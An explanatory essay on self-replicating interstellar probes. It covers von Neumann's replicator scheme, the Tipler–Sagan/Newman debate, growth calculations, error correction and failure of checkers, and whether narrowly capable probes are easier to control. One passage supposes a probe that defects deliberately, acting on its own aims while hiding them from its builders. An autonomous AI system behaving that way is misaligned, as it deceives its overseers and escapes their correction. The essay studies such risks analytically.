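# Are narrowly capable self-replicating probes easier to control than generally intelligent ones?

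## What is a self-replicating probe, and what would make one narrow?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft, so far hypothetical, that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from material it finds there and sends the copies on to further stars. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s. Robert Freitas published the first concept for such a spacecraft in 1980. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) describes his design as a starship powered by nuclear fusion, with a 450-tonne robotic factory as its payload. Self-replication is economically attractive because the builders pay for only one probe, and the rest are made from the asteroids and moons of other stars.

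The idea of self-replicating probes became well known through a dispute about extraterrestrial life. Starting in 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any civilization able to signal between the stars would eventually build such probes, and that extraterrestrial civilizations therefore do not exist (summarized in Taylor and Dorin, *More Recent Developments*). Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no prudent civilization would build them.

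One possible answer to Sagan and Newman is to limit the probes' intelligence. A narrow probe has a fixed set of skills for travelling, mining, building and reporting, and it cannot learn new kinds of task or redesign itself. A general probe can learn, plan and invent across most kinds of task at human level or above. Sagan and Newman were worried about copying, which takes very little intelligence, as von Neumann's scheme shows. Making a probe narrow may therefore not remove the danger, even though it seems an obvious way to make the probe easier to control.

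### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann started from a puzzle about how a machine could contain the complete description of itself that it needs to build a copy. If the description is part of the machine, it seems that the description must also contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

His solution has four components, labeled here as in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). The constructor, A, builds any machine whose blueprint it receives. The copier, B, duplicates blueprints without interpreting them. The controller, C, switches the constructor and copier on in turn. The fourth component is the blueprint, f(A + B + C), which describes only the other three.

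To replicate, the controller first starts the copier, which makes a second blueprint, f(A + B + C). It then starts the constructor, which follows the blueprint's instructions to build a new constructor, copier and controller from parts in the surroundings. Finally, the controller attaches the spare blueprint to the new machine and releases it, so there are now two copies of (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C). The blueprint is used both as instructions for the constructor and as data for the copier. Because the copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, the blueprint doesn't need to include a description of itself.

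Living cells use the same arrangement. Freitas and Merkle match the constructor to the ribosomes, which build proteins, and the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA. Von Neumann himself said in a lecture in Pasadena in September 1948, before anyone knew the structure of DNA, that the instructions do roughly the work of a gene (quoted in History of Information's *John von Neumann Compares the Functions of Genes to Self-Reproducing Automata*).

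The parallel extends to heredity. If someone adds a further device, D, to the blueprint, the old machine builds an offspring that includes D and gives it the longer blueprint, so all later descendants have D as well. Accidental changes can be inherited the same way. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, restate that damage to the plans for the constructor, copier or controller leaves the offspring sterile, while a change that affects only D is inherited. Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, stress that von Neumann wanted machines that could undergo heritable mutations and grow more complex over the generations. The builder of a well-behaved probe wants copying without evolution, and so has to remove a capacity that von Neumann included on purpose.

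Von Neumann's scheme leaves out fuel, an energy supply and any means of self-repair. The only version he worked out in detail was a machine on an abstract grid of squares, where new parts appear from nothing. It was unfinished when he died in 1957, and other researchers completed it. The machine and its blueprint occupied about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran a version on a computer until 1995.

### From arrival to launch

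A real probe has to find its own parts. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) describes how a probe might, on arrival, head for asteroids and moons with accessible raw materials, build small surveying craft to map the system, and pick a base. He favours a large moon over an asteroid for the factory, because material is hard to handle in near-weightlessness and no single asteroid holds all the materials the probe needs.

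The probe then mines asteroids. Metallic ones contain an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt, which the probe can separate by reacting it with carbon monoxide. Each metal turns into a gas under different conditions (nickel at about 55°C and ordinary pressure, iron at 175°C and a hundred times that pressure) and can then be recovered as nearly pure metal. Carbon-rich asteroids provide carbon for plastics, and rocky ones provide silica for glass and minerals for ceramics. Chemical plant, furnaces and printers turn these materials into components, and robots assemble the components into a second probe. The whole industrial site does the job of the constructor in von Neumann's scheme.

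Meanwhile, the probe's computer copies the stored description, checks the copy and loads it into the new machine. The new probe gets fuel, or a push from an external source such as a laser, and leaves for another star. The parent may stay behind to explore, build more probes or follow any other instructions it carries. Ellery's examples of further tasks include building space habitats and, more controversially, seeding life on planets that might be able to support it.

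No machine today can do all of this. Ellery reported in 2022 that 3D-printed electric motors existed and that he had identified a way to print neural-network circuitry from similar materials, and in 2025 he still called self-replication a near-term capability. Others are less hopeful. Taylor and Dorin, in *The Next Evolution*, consider designing a physical machine that can make all its own components an unsolved problem, and they call one that also gathers all its own raw materials "a distant dream". The metallurgist Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, lists four obstacles. Ore has to be concentrated without gravity, water or air; furnaces need heat-resistant linings that are themselves made in furnaces; machines age in transit; and closure, the share of its own parts that a replicator can make without supplies from home, is incomplete. A 1980 NASA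 study assumed closure of 90 to 96 per cent, but Marinko points out that the remaining parts are the hardest to make: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. Only the problem of ageing depends on travel time. Marinko assumes voyages of tens of thousands of years, while Ellery's probes would fly for about a century. Marinko's essay is one practitioner's judgement, and he grants that no law of physics rules out self-replicating probes.

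### How few generations fill a galaxy

Let r be the number of copies that each probe builds per generation and i the number of generations. If every probe, old or new, keeps building, each one becomes 1 + r probes in every round, and a single founder leads to a population of

N = (1 + r)^i

With r = 2 the population triples each time:

| Generations | Probes in existence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 243 |
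| 10 | 59,049 |
| 13 | 1.6 million |
| 20 | 3.5 billion |
| 24 | 282 billion |

The last figure is of the same order of magnitude as the number of stars in the Milky Way. Ellery also arrives at 24 generations, but gets a population of 424 billion because he adds up the populations of all 24. Each population already includes the surviving parents, so the sum counts them again, and it counts the founder 24 times. The error inflates the total by half but doesn't affect his argument.

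The number of copies each probe makes has little effect on the outcome. Ellery finds that making three copies per generation shortens the job only from 24 generations to 20. If each probe built only two copies in its whole working life, the newest generation would double each time instead of tripling, but it would still pass 270 billion after 38 doublings.

The formula doesn't include distance, so 24 generations is a minimum. Ellery assumes that the first flights last 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, which covers ten light years. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so crossing it in hops of that length would take 10,000 generations. The count stays near 24 only if flights are much longer. Either way, the crossing takes about a million years, nearly all of it in transit, since Ellery expects a probe to copy itself in a few years at most. The small count is alarming if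 the fear is about the number of probes, but the large count is worse if the fear is about mistakes that build up from copy to copy.

### Two kinds of generality

A machine can be general in what it builds or in what it thinks about. Von Neumann's universal constructor is general in what it builds. Given a description and materials, it can build anything, including itself, and it doesn't need to understand the result. A 3D printer works in a similar way, making a vase or a gun part depending on the file it receives, but a universal constructor can make a far wider range of things.

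So a probe with narrow intelligence is not necessarily harmless. Ellery observes that a probe with universal construction, once settled in a star system, could build any other device, from observation posts to space colonies. The same probe could build weapons if its stored description specified them, even if its controller were as simple as a washing machine's. What such a probe does depends on that description and on who can change it.

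A cautious designer could also limit what a probe can build by giving it a factory that makes only probe parts. Self-replication does not require a universal constructor, a result that Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits to Christopher Langton. Barry McMullin, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, calls universality "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to copy itself. This limit would make the probe safer, but only to a degree, because a starfaring factory would still have to make excavators, chemical plant, an interstellar engine and perhaps a nuclear reactor. Ellery thinks such a probe could build a reactor from lunar material.

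Ellery argues that to exceed its programming and replicate without limit, a replicator must be able to inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs. He would withhold these abilities and make the control system read-only so that it cannot learn, which would make the probe narrow in the strict sense. Yet in the same article he calls for learning and hypothesis formation in any craft that has to explore unknown star systems, and in 2025 he wrote that the onboard artificial intelligence must be capable enough to run the probe but constrained in its wider abilities. Limiting the probe's abilities is in tension with making it capable enough to explore, and a probe that met both aims would fall somewhere between narrow and general.

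His requirements for escape are also too strict. A replicator that cannot redesign itself can still multiply without limit if its instructions include no condition for stopping.

### What control means, and five ways to lose it

Self-replicating probes are under control if they stay within set limits on their number and location, they do what their builders intended, and their builders can correct them after launch. Every generation of their descendants must also meet these three conditions.

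The last part sets replicators apart from other machines. Unlike an engineer who certifies a single bridge, the designer of a replicator is responsible for every copy that descends from it, most of them built long after the designer's death and where no one can inspect them. Among 282 billion probes, a fault that affects one in a billion would affect about 280, and some of those might pass it on.

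Ellery suggests that the builders could broadcast improved designs to probes already in flight or at work. But at ten light years, news of a problem takes ten years to reach home and the fix takes another ten to return. A probe that copies itself every few years would have multiplied several times by then. A receiver that accepts new instructions from home may also accept them from somebody else.

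Control can fail in at least five ways:

- Runaway copying is replication that continues beyond the number or place its builders intended. It needs no change in the machine, only a missing or broken limit. Proposals for such limits include a generation counter, which each probe hands on with one step removed until copying ends.
- Heritable change is an alteration in one probe that is passed on to the copies it makes, like the alterations to D in von Neumann's scheme. If an altered line copies itself faster than the original, it may come to outnumber it.
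- A specification error is a mistake in what the machine was told to do, which it then carries out faithfully. Here accurate copying makes matters worse, since every descendant receives the mistake intact.
- Seizure by others means that an outsider, whether a rival faction at home or another civilization, gains the power to rewrite the probes' instructions. With a universal constructor on board, the outsider gains a factory as well.
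- Deliberate defection is the case in which a probe works out what its builders want, has aims that differ from theirs, and acts on its own aims, perhaps while it hides the fact.

Only deliberate defection requires the ability to plan. The other four can happen to a machine that understands nothing, and a narrow probe might be less able than a general one to notice them.

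## Why did Sagan and Newman say such probes should never be built?

Sagan and Newman were responding to Frank Tipler. His paper *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society, 1980) used self-replicating probes to argue that humans are alone. Five years earlier, Michael Hart had argued that extraterrestrials have had ample time to reach Earth, so their absence suggests that they don't exist. Tipler added von Neumann's self-replicating machine, which makes the journey cheap. He thought that nothing could stop the replication once it had begun, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026).

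### Tipler's argument

A civilization can explore the Galaxy by paying for only a few probes, enough that at least one copies itself at another star. The copies then reach the remaining stars "with no further expense to the original species", as Tipler put it (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell*, 2026). If the builders want contact, their probes can make themselves obvious. Tipler's example was a Coca-Cola advertisement a thousand miles across, in orbit around the other species' planet.

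Tipler estimated that self-replicating probes could fill the Galaxy in 300 million years. The Sun is 4.6 billion years old and many stars are older, so an earlier civilization's probes should have arrived long ago. Nobody has found any, so he concluded that no such civilization exists.

The estimate of 300 million years corresponds to crossing 100,000 light years at 100 kilometres per second. Tipler later gave the speed in his flight plan as 30 kilometres per second, at which the crossing takes a billion years. That is still less than a quarter of the Sun's age, so the argument works even with slow ships, but it depends on the claim that somebody would choose to build the probes.

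### The letters of 1982

*Physics Today* printed a short version of Tipler's case in April 1981 and readers' replies in March 1982, under the heading *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. Several readers doubted that anyone would pay for a probe. The astronomer Frank Drake calculated that launching one at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 10²² joules, or a century of American energy production. Tipler answered that Drake had overestimated the cost by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and that a slow probe would cost between 3 and 30 billion dollars. Michael Gerver, a fusion researcher, thought even 30 billion dollars was too much for a project with no return for 10,000 years.

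Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, asked whether releasing such machines would be wise. He wrote that no template guarantees a perfect copy, and that cosmic rays would keep altering the probes' instructions in flight. Altered machines might acquire different motivations, and one might return home to destroy its makers' biosphere. He also worried that the probes would compete with their builders for the raw materials of other star systems. Even an unaltered probe would pose this last danger, because it would use up material that its builders' descendants may want.

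Benford expected a prudent society to limit its probes to a few hundred parsecs from home. A region with a radius of 300 parsecs, or about 1,000 light years, contains roughly ten million stars. The Galaxy's disk has room for about 2,500 such regions, which fits his guess that thousands of civilizations could each explore a neighbourhood without much overlap. His proposal allows a civilization to use self-replicating probes, as long as every copy stays within the distance limit.

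Two other letters raised the possibility of hostile machines. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that some probes would eventually stop recognizing their own kind and would break up other probes for parts. They offered this as a reason why a civilization's probes might never reach Earth. Eric Jones and Barham Smith, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, asked, "How could we guarantee the von Neumann machines wouldn't turn on us?" But they put more weight on their expectation that human migrants would soon follow any sophisticated probe.

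### Sagan and Newman's reply

In 1983, Sagan and Newman published their answer, *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, in the same journal as Tipler's original paper. They called his approach solipsistic because it makes humanity the only technological species, contrary to the Copernican principle that Earth has no special place in the universe.

Their case against the probes survives in two useful summaries, by Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, and by Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012). It can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

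1. Self-replicating probes build copies from local matter, and the copies do the same, so their number grows exponentially.
2. Some probe will undergo a heritable change that lets its descendants exceed any reasonable limit on their reproduction, or that turns them against their makers' world.
3. Descendants without a limit would go on copying until they had turned all the matter in the Galaxy into probes, endangering their makers and every other species they met.
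4. Once the probes have left for other stars, their builders cannot reliably recall or stop them.
5. A wise civilization would foresee all this before it built the first probe, and would value its survival more than anything the probes could bring.

Therefore, no wise civilization would build self-replicating probes.

The argument also needs a fourth premise that the summaries do not state, which is that builders could not always recall a line of probes that had changed. If they could, they would have little to fear.

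If such probes had been built, they would already have consumed a large share of the Galaxy's raw materials, and astronomers see no sign of that. Tipler concluded that no one exists to build them, while Sagan and Newman concluded that civilizations able to build them exist but have all refrained. The absence of probes is consistent with both explanations.

In a 1983 passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, Robert Freitas argued that the observations exclude only civilizations with "rapacious, cancer-like" technology, and that millions of quieter ones could escape notice. His argument weakens Tipler's conclusion, because well-behaved probes might be hard to see. It also weakens Sagan and Newman's inference, because a civilization might have built probes that stopped when they were supposed to.

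### How much intelligence the argument requires

Most of Sagan and Newman's argument applies to a machine that can do nothing except travel, mine and copy itself:

| Step | What the machine must be able to do |
|---|---|
| The number of probes grows exponentially | Copy itself |
| A limit on copying fails, and descendants inherit the failure | Copy itself, with an occasional error |
| Probes use up the matter within reach | Mine and copy itself |
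| Probes attack their makers deliberately | Have aims and make plans |
| The builders cannot stop the probes | Nothing more, because distance delays any response |

A narrow probe cannot form the "suicidal plan" that Benford's letter mentions, but it could still do great damage in its home system by accident. If it lost the instruction to leave the asteroids there alone, it would mine them, along with any habitats or machines it could not distinguish from ore.

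Wiley thinks Sagan and Newman pictured a rather simple machine, an otherwise ordinary space probe to which a civilization slightly more advanced than ours had recklessly added self-replication. He thinks Tipler's side pictured a brilliant machine that would recognize a dangerously abnormal copy. If he is right, Sagan and Newman were warning about narrow probes.

Machines can replicate out of control without being able to redesign themselves. Ellery considers that ability necessary for runaway copying, but in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022) he describes a counter that limits how many copies each machine can make, and accepts that a malfunction in it could lead to uncontrolled replication.

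### Testing the growth figure

According to Centauri Dreams, Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of replication than Tipler had. A total sometimes quoted for their argument is 10⁴⁷ machines after 150 generations. If the population doubles in each generation, the total is

2¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴⁵

which is about 70 times smaller. To reach 10⁴⁷ in 150 generations, the population would have to grow by a factor of 2.06 each time instead of 2. Alternatively, it could go on doubling for six more generations. The discrepancy therefore makes little difference to the argument. Whether 150 doublings could ever take place matters much more.

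Far fewer doublings are enough to explore the Galaxy. The physicist Gregory Matloff has calculated a slow expansion in which probes cross to another star only when it passes close by. Centauri Dreams reports his result as two occupied systems after 500,000 years and 68.7 billion after 18 million years, or 36 doublings. By then probes have reached a large share of the Galaxy's stars, and the mission is nearly complete. The other 114 doublings could occur only if the probes went on copying themselves in systems that already had one. Tipler's forecast and Sagan and Newman's catastrophe thus start with the same machine but differ in whether it stops copying itself once the exploring is done.

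Travel sets a further limit. Suppose that the population doubles every 500 years and that the frontier advances at a tenth of the speed of light through a disk 1,000 light years thick. Ellery gives the local density of stars as 0.004 per cubic light year. The probes can then reach the following numbers of stars:

| Doublings | Years | Distance reached (light years) | Stars within reach | Probes, if doubling continued |
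|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12,500 | 1,250 | 20 million | 34 million |
| 80 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 200 million | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 150 | 75,000 | 7,500 | 700 million | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ |

After 150 doublings, there would be about a milligram of matter per probe, even if the probes had dismantled the stars. A probe that can travel between stars and build copies of itself cannot be that light, so the doubling would have to stop long before then.

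The mass of the asteroids gives a rough estimate of when the doubling would end. Ellery puts the present mass of our asteroid belt at about a thousandth of the Earth's, or 6 × 10²¹ kilograms. Tipler's probe had a payload of about 1,000 tons, so a belt like ours contains enough mass for some 6 × 10¹⁵ probes. If every star within reach had such a belt, the probes would use them all up at around the 80th doubling. After that, the population could grow only as fast as probes reached new stars. Over the next 500 years, the number of stars within reach would rise by 2.5 per cent, but continued doubling would require a rise of 100 per cent.

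The travel limit would slow a galactic runaway but not prevent it. Probes with no stopping rule would still consume each system they reached, and at a tenth of the speed of light they could cross the Galaxy in about a million years. That is short enough, compared with the Galaxy's age, for Sagan and Newman's argument.

The limit hardly applies within a single star system. One probe and its descendants would exhaust the belt in 53 doublings. Ellery expects replication to take a few years at most, and at five years per doubling, exhausting the belt would take about 265 years. Shortages of particular elements would probably stop replication sooner. Freitas and Merkle also expect real replicators to wear out or be damaged after a finite number of copies, although the population still grows if each machine makes more than one working copy before it fails.

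Help from home would arrive too late. If a probe's replication limit failed ten light years away and the builders sent a ship at a tenth of the speed of light, that probe could multiply into about four million in the 110 years before the ship arrived.

Some researchers have argued that self-replicating probes must fail after a certain number of generations, which would confine them to a small part of the Galaxy. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, examined that claim by considering likely growth rates, methods of propulsion, the size of the initial economy, and the motives of builders and machines. He concluded that, given favourable initial conditions, the probes may spread freely on a galactic scale. If so, builders cannot rely on such failures to contain them. But Ashworth draws a much more modest conclusion than Tipler from the absence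 of probes in the Solar System. He regards it as weak evidence about other civilizations, since it is compatible with one or a very few of them in the Galaxy.

### Could everyone abstain?

Abstaining from building probes can be an explanation of why nobody sees any, or advice to someone thinking of building them. The objections to it are stronger or weaker depending on which is meant.

As an explanation, it has to cover every civilization that could build the probes, because a single builder is enough to fill the Galaxy. Wiley's estimate of how many probes should be in the Solar System gives an idea of how strict the requirement is. He multiplies four quantities:

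N = S × f × m × G

Here S is the number of societies that ever arise, counting colonies separately, f is the fraction of them that send probes, m is the number of missions each of those societies sends, and G is the fraction of the Galaxy that each mission reaches. Wiley takes S to be between 100,000 and 10 billion, f to be at least a tenth, m to be between 1 and 10, and G to be at least a hundredth. This gives between 100 and 100 billion probes in the Solar System today.

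By the same formula, the expected number falls below one only if fewer than one society in 1,000 sends probes, using Wiley's lowest values for the other quantities, or fewer than one in 100 billion, using his highest. All of these inputs are guesses, and if technological societies are much rarer than Wiley assumes, a much smaller share of them would have to abstain. But if they are common, almost all of them would have to abstain, including the colonies.

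Sagan and Newman's defenders can reply that the decisions are not independent, because every civilization capable of building the probes can do the same arithmetic about exponential growth. An analyst quoted in Space Daily's *Are Self Replicating Starships Practical* similarly argues that extraterrestrials could develop the same fear and avoid the technology. Shared reasoning makes widespread restraint more plausible than it would be if each civilization decided independently. But it is a weak guarantee, since one faction that judged the risk differently, or cared less about it, could launch a probe on its own.

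Prudence might also lead a civilization to build self-replicating probes. Ellery argues that a civilization afraid of unknown rivals would want to explore its surroundings quietly and thoroughly, and that such probes are the most efficient way to do it. The first civilization to expand could also choose resources without competition. A government that reasoned this way would consider it dangerous not to build the probes.

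Ellery objects mainly that the machines are too useful to give up. For a small initial investment, they could industrialize the Moon, scout ahead for migrants and help a species survive a disaster on its home planet. Ellery therefore considers giving them up unrealistic and wants engineers to deal with the risk directly. The machines' usefulness is a good reason to doubt that everyone will abstain, but it doesn't show that building them is wise, because the builders would get most of the benefit while the danger would extend to every species within reach.

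Tipler had already addressed the danger in his 1980 paper. According to Wiley, Tipler conceded that probes might mutate and reproduce in ways nobody intended, but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can build in restrictions so fundamental that an altered probe never works at all. Wiley supports him with figures on how rarely computers miscopy data and how rarely dividing human cells become malignant. If such restrictions are possible, a prudent civilization could build probes after all, and the second of Sagan and Newman's premises fails. But the restrictions would have to work in about a hundred billion machines, and they protect only against changes to the design. A probe whose original instructions contained no adequate stopping rule would pass every check for copying errors and continue to multiply.

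Humanity could follow Sagan and Newman's advice not to build such probes even if other civilizations did not. If other builders were common, this would make little difference to the Galaxy's future, since one of them would probably release probes anyway. But if Tipler is right that nobody else exists, the decision is humanity's alone, and refraining would prevent the danger for as long as every human society kept to it. The advice would therefore have its greatest effect if Tipler's conclusion, which Sagan and Newman rejected, were true.

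## Can a narrow probe be copied billions of times without changing?

Sagan and Newman's second premise was that some probe would eventually undergo a heritable change. Tipler thought that engineers could rule this out, and Wiley suggested that a simple checksum might be enough. They are very probably right about the stored description, because existing methods can keep a file intact through far more copies than there are stars in the Galaxy. The machinery that reads the description, checks it and builds from it is harder to keep unchanged, and most of the remaining risk lies there.

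### Protecting the stored description

An error-detecting code adds extra data to a message so that a reader can tell whether the message has changed. The simplest version is a parity bit, which is set so that each block has an even number of ones. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd, so the reader knows that the block contains an error but not where it is. With more check bits, a decoder can also locate and correct the error.

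*To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* by Ellery and Eiben reviews error-correcting codes that a replicator on the Moon could use. One Hamming code adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can correct any single altered bit among the seven. The Reed-Solomon code in the international standard for spacecraft adds 32 symbols to every 223 and can correct up to 16 damaged symbols, even if they are adjacent. The standard combines it with a second code, and engineers can nest further codes until the error rate is as low as they like. The memory and hardware required grow only linearly, while the error rate falls exponentially.

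Ellery and Eiben consider one wrong bit in 10⁹ routine for space systems, and one in 10¹⁵ desirable for a population of a million replicators. A galactic fleet would need an even lower error rate. If a probe's description has 10¹² bits (about 125 gigabytes), then at one wrong bit in 10¹⁵, one copy in a thousand would contain an error, so 10¹¹ copies would include 100 million with errors. The probe therefore also needs a final test that rejects any copy that still contains an error.

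For the final test, the builders can use a calculation that reduces the whole description to a single number of 256 bits. They store the correct number with the description. Before a new probe starts work, it repeats the calculation on its own copy and compares the results. With a well-designed calculation, a random alteration produces the correct number with a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Even if every one of 10¹¹ copies suffered damage, the expected number to pass the test would be

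10¹¹ × 2⁻²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁶⁶

Damage to the stored number does not threaten control either, since it only causes a sound copy to fail the check. But the estimate applies only to accidental changes. Someone able to rewrite the description could also calculate a new number to match it.

Freitas and Merkle compare the check to an activation key. If the key is wrong, construction stops, or the machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. Their natural counterpart is *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism that deletes up to 15 per cent of the DNA in its working nucleus in each replication cycle and can remove foreign genes in the process.

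### When the checker breaks

The risk is 10⁻⁶⁶ only if the checker works. A broken checker is much more dangerous, though not every fault matters. If it rejects everything, the line of probes ends. The harm may stop with one probe even if the checker accepts everything, because the next probe builds a new checker from the same intact description.

The fault becomes heritable if the parent's checker isn't working when an error enters the part of the description that specifies the checker. Even if the description is intact, the fault can become heritable if faulty tools build faulty checkers.

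Suppose that one copy in 10⁹ has a checker that accepts everything and passes this fault on. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has a self-replicating probe on which to measure it. Among 10¹¹ copies, there would then be

10¹¹ × 10⁻⁹ = 100

lines without a working checker. They need not differ from the other probes in any other way at first, but from then on they would pass on whatever copying errors occurred.

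A second checker helps enormously if its failures are independent of the first one's. The chance that both break in the same copy is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁸, which gives 10⁻⁷ expected lines among 10¹¹ copies. Even a slight tendency to fail together removes most of this benefit:

| Arrangement | Expected unchecked lines among 10¹¹ copies |
|---|---|
| One checker | 100 |
| Two checkers, fully independent | 0.0000001 |
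| Two checkers, with one failure in a million disabling both | 0.0001 |
| Two checkers, with one failure in a hundred disabling both | 1 |

Two checkers of the same design share every design mistake. A contaminated batch of material may spoil both if the same factory builds them, and a burst of radiation may hit both at once. Builders who want the checkers to fail independently would have to use different designs, materials and production lines, which would make the probe larger and slower to copy.

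A line of probes can also lose one checker, continue with the other, and lose that one in a later generation. This matters little if the probes fill the Galaxy in 24 rounds of copying. But with short flights, an average probe might have 5,000 ancestors. About a million of the 10¹¹ probes would then have inherited one broken checker (10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁻⁹ × 5,000), and the expected number of lines that lose both would rise to about 0.001. To prevent this, the builders could have each checker test the other and refuse to start a probe in which either has failed.

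The probe has to carry all this equipment because interstellar space provides no error correction. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) makes the same point about simulated replicators. A programmer can protect von Neumann's machine from noise by adding error correction to the entire grid on which it runs, but that would not show that the machine itself can cope with errors.

The circuits that read and check are also unreliable. Von Neumann's remedy was to duplicate components and take a majority vote after every step. This works only if each component's failure rate is below a threshold, and the number of duplicates required grows slowly with the logarithm of the circuit's size. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) uses a similar method in a self-reproducing network of simple artificial neurons. The network keeps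 several copies of each bit, reads the majority value and then rewrites all of them. For one self-copying run of 1.66 million steps, the calculated upper limit on the chance of failure is about 6 in 10 million at one noise level. Over 10¹¹ runs, that limit would allow about 60,000 failures, so a galactic fleet would need more duplication, quieter components or both.

### Wiley's comparison with cancer

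Wiley estimates the risk of runaway copying by comparing probes with human cells. He puts the number of cell divisions in a human lifetime at about 10¹⁶, and the number of probe copies needed to explore the Galaxy at about 10¹¹, one for each star. The body therefore makes about 100,000 times as many copies as the mission would, yet many people never develop a malignant tumour. Wiley concludes that the risk of a "cancer" among the probes should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk, and that deliberate engineering should reduce it by many more orders of magnitude.

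Cancer causes around 30 per cent of deaths in developed countries, according to Ellery. If a fatal cancer occurs in 0.3 of lifetimes, the rate is 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ per cell division. At that rate, 10¹¹ probe copies would carry a risk of about 3 in a million. This would be very reassuring if copying a probe were as safe as dividing a cell, but Wiley's comparison doesn't establish that.

The risk of cancer per cell division varies between species. Within a species, larger and longer-lived individuals have more cancer, but larger and longer-lived species do not have more than others, which is known as Peto's paradox. A species with a thousand times as many cells must therefore have a far lower risk per division. Evolution has apparently adjusted each species' defences to its body size. A probe would have only the defences its designers gave it, and they could not test those defences on a hundred billion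 copies beforehand.

The total number of copies also matters less than how many are made in succession along each line of descent. Cancer requires several mutations to accumulate in the same line of cells. If it takes three, the chance that a given cell has all of them grows roughly with the cube of the number of divisions behind it. Ordinary human cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions. A probe with 5,000 ancestors has a hundred times as many copying events behind it, which would make three changes a million times more likely and more than cancel Wiley's factor of 100,000. If the probes fill the Galaxy in only 24 rounds of copying, their lines are shorter than those of cells, and the same calculation makes the three changes less likely in a probe than in a cell.

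Probes also have an advantage over cells, according to Ellery, because machines don't copy themselves by default. Some biologists think division is a cell's natural state, so damage to the restraints on division sets the cell dividing. A probe's designers can require a series of correct signals before it starts to copy itself, and most damage would then prevent copying.

However, cancer shows what happens when a checker breaks. Cells that lose certain genes for repairing copying errors mutate 100 to 1,000 times as fast as healthy ones, which makes the remaining steps towards cancer much more likely. Wiley's comparison shows that a system can make 10¹⁶ copies with few disasters, but the risk per probe would depend on how reliable its checkers are, and there are no data on that.

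### Errors that never touch the program

Wiley's other evidence is that computers refresh every bit of their memory thousands of times a second with almost no undetected errors. But a probe has to reproduce bearings, lenses and furnaces as well as data. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), a blog essay on engineered replicators, explains that physical parts need a different kind of protection because their errors are often gradual, as when a dimension drifts or a material becomes less pure, whereas a bit is either right or wrong. Engineers control these gradual errors by measurement, feedback and testing.

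Kowald (2015) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that copying errors would eventually stop the probes. He starts with ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins and are partly made of protein themselves. A ribosome that makes mistakes builds worse ribosomes, which then make more mistakes. In mathematical models from the 1970s, if accuracy is below a critical level, quality falls with each generation until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that level, where living cells normally operate, the error rate stabilizes.

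A probe's machine tools also build the next generation of machine tools, and Kowald stresses that they can deteriorate without a single changed bit in the probe's computers. His model gives each probe a functional status S, which starts at 1 and falls by the same proportion with every generation n:

S(n) = qⁿ

Copying takes longer as S falls, and it stops altogether when S reaches a minimum, S_d. The time needed for a copy is

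T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

Kowald assumes that each copy loses 5 per cent of its parent's function (q = 0.95), that copying stops when function falls to 10 per cent of the original (S_d = 0.1), and that the first copy takes 500 years (k = 425). In the model, stars are 5 light years apart and the probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light. They need 29,000 years to explore the first 100 light years and another 114,000 for the next 100. After 45 generations their function is below the minimum for copying, so the expansion never gets past 225 light years. At the stellar density that Ellery uses, that region contains about 190,000 stars.

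Kowald calls this a toy model, and the outcome depends heavily on the assumed loss. Keeping his other figures, one can calculate when the probes would fail with more accurate manufacture:

| Loss of function per copy | Generation at which copying fails | Distance at 5 light years per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 light years |
| 1% | 230 | 1,150 light years |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 11,510 light years |
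| 0.01% | 23,025 | 115,125 light years |

If probes lost one part in 10,000 of their function per generation, they could cross the Galaxy. Even with Kowald's loss of 5 per cent, a probe would keep 29 per cent of its original function after 24 generations, so a plan with few generations and very long flights would succeed. The formula also assumes that every copy is worse than its parent, which excludes the possibility that copying stays stable, as it does in living cells.

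Kowald concedes that builders could avoid the catastrophe, but argues that they would choose not to. Tighter quality control requires more equipment and makes the probe reject more parts, which slows copying. Builders who live for at most a few thousand years would prefer quick results from nearby stars to a probe that can reproduce forever. This may be true of some civilizations, but, like abstention, it explains the absence of probes only if it is true of all of them.

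Builders could not rely on such a decline to control their probes, either. Kowald's model represents the whole machine by one number, so all its parts fail at the same rate, but in a real probe the checker might fail long before the factory did.

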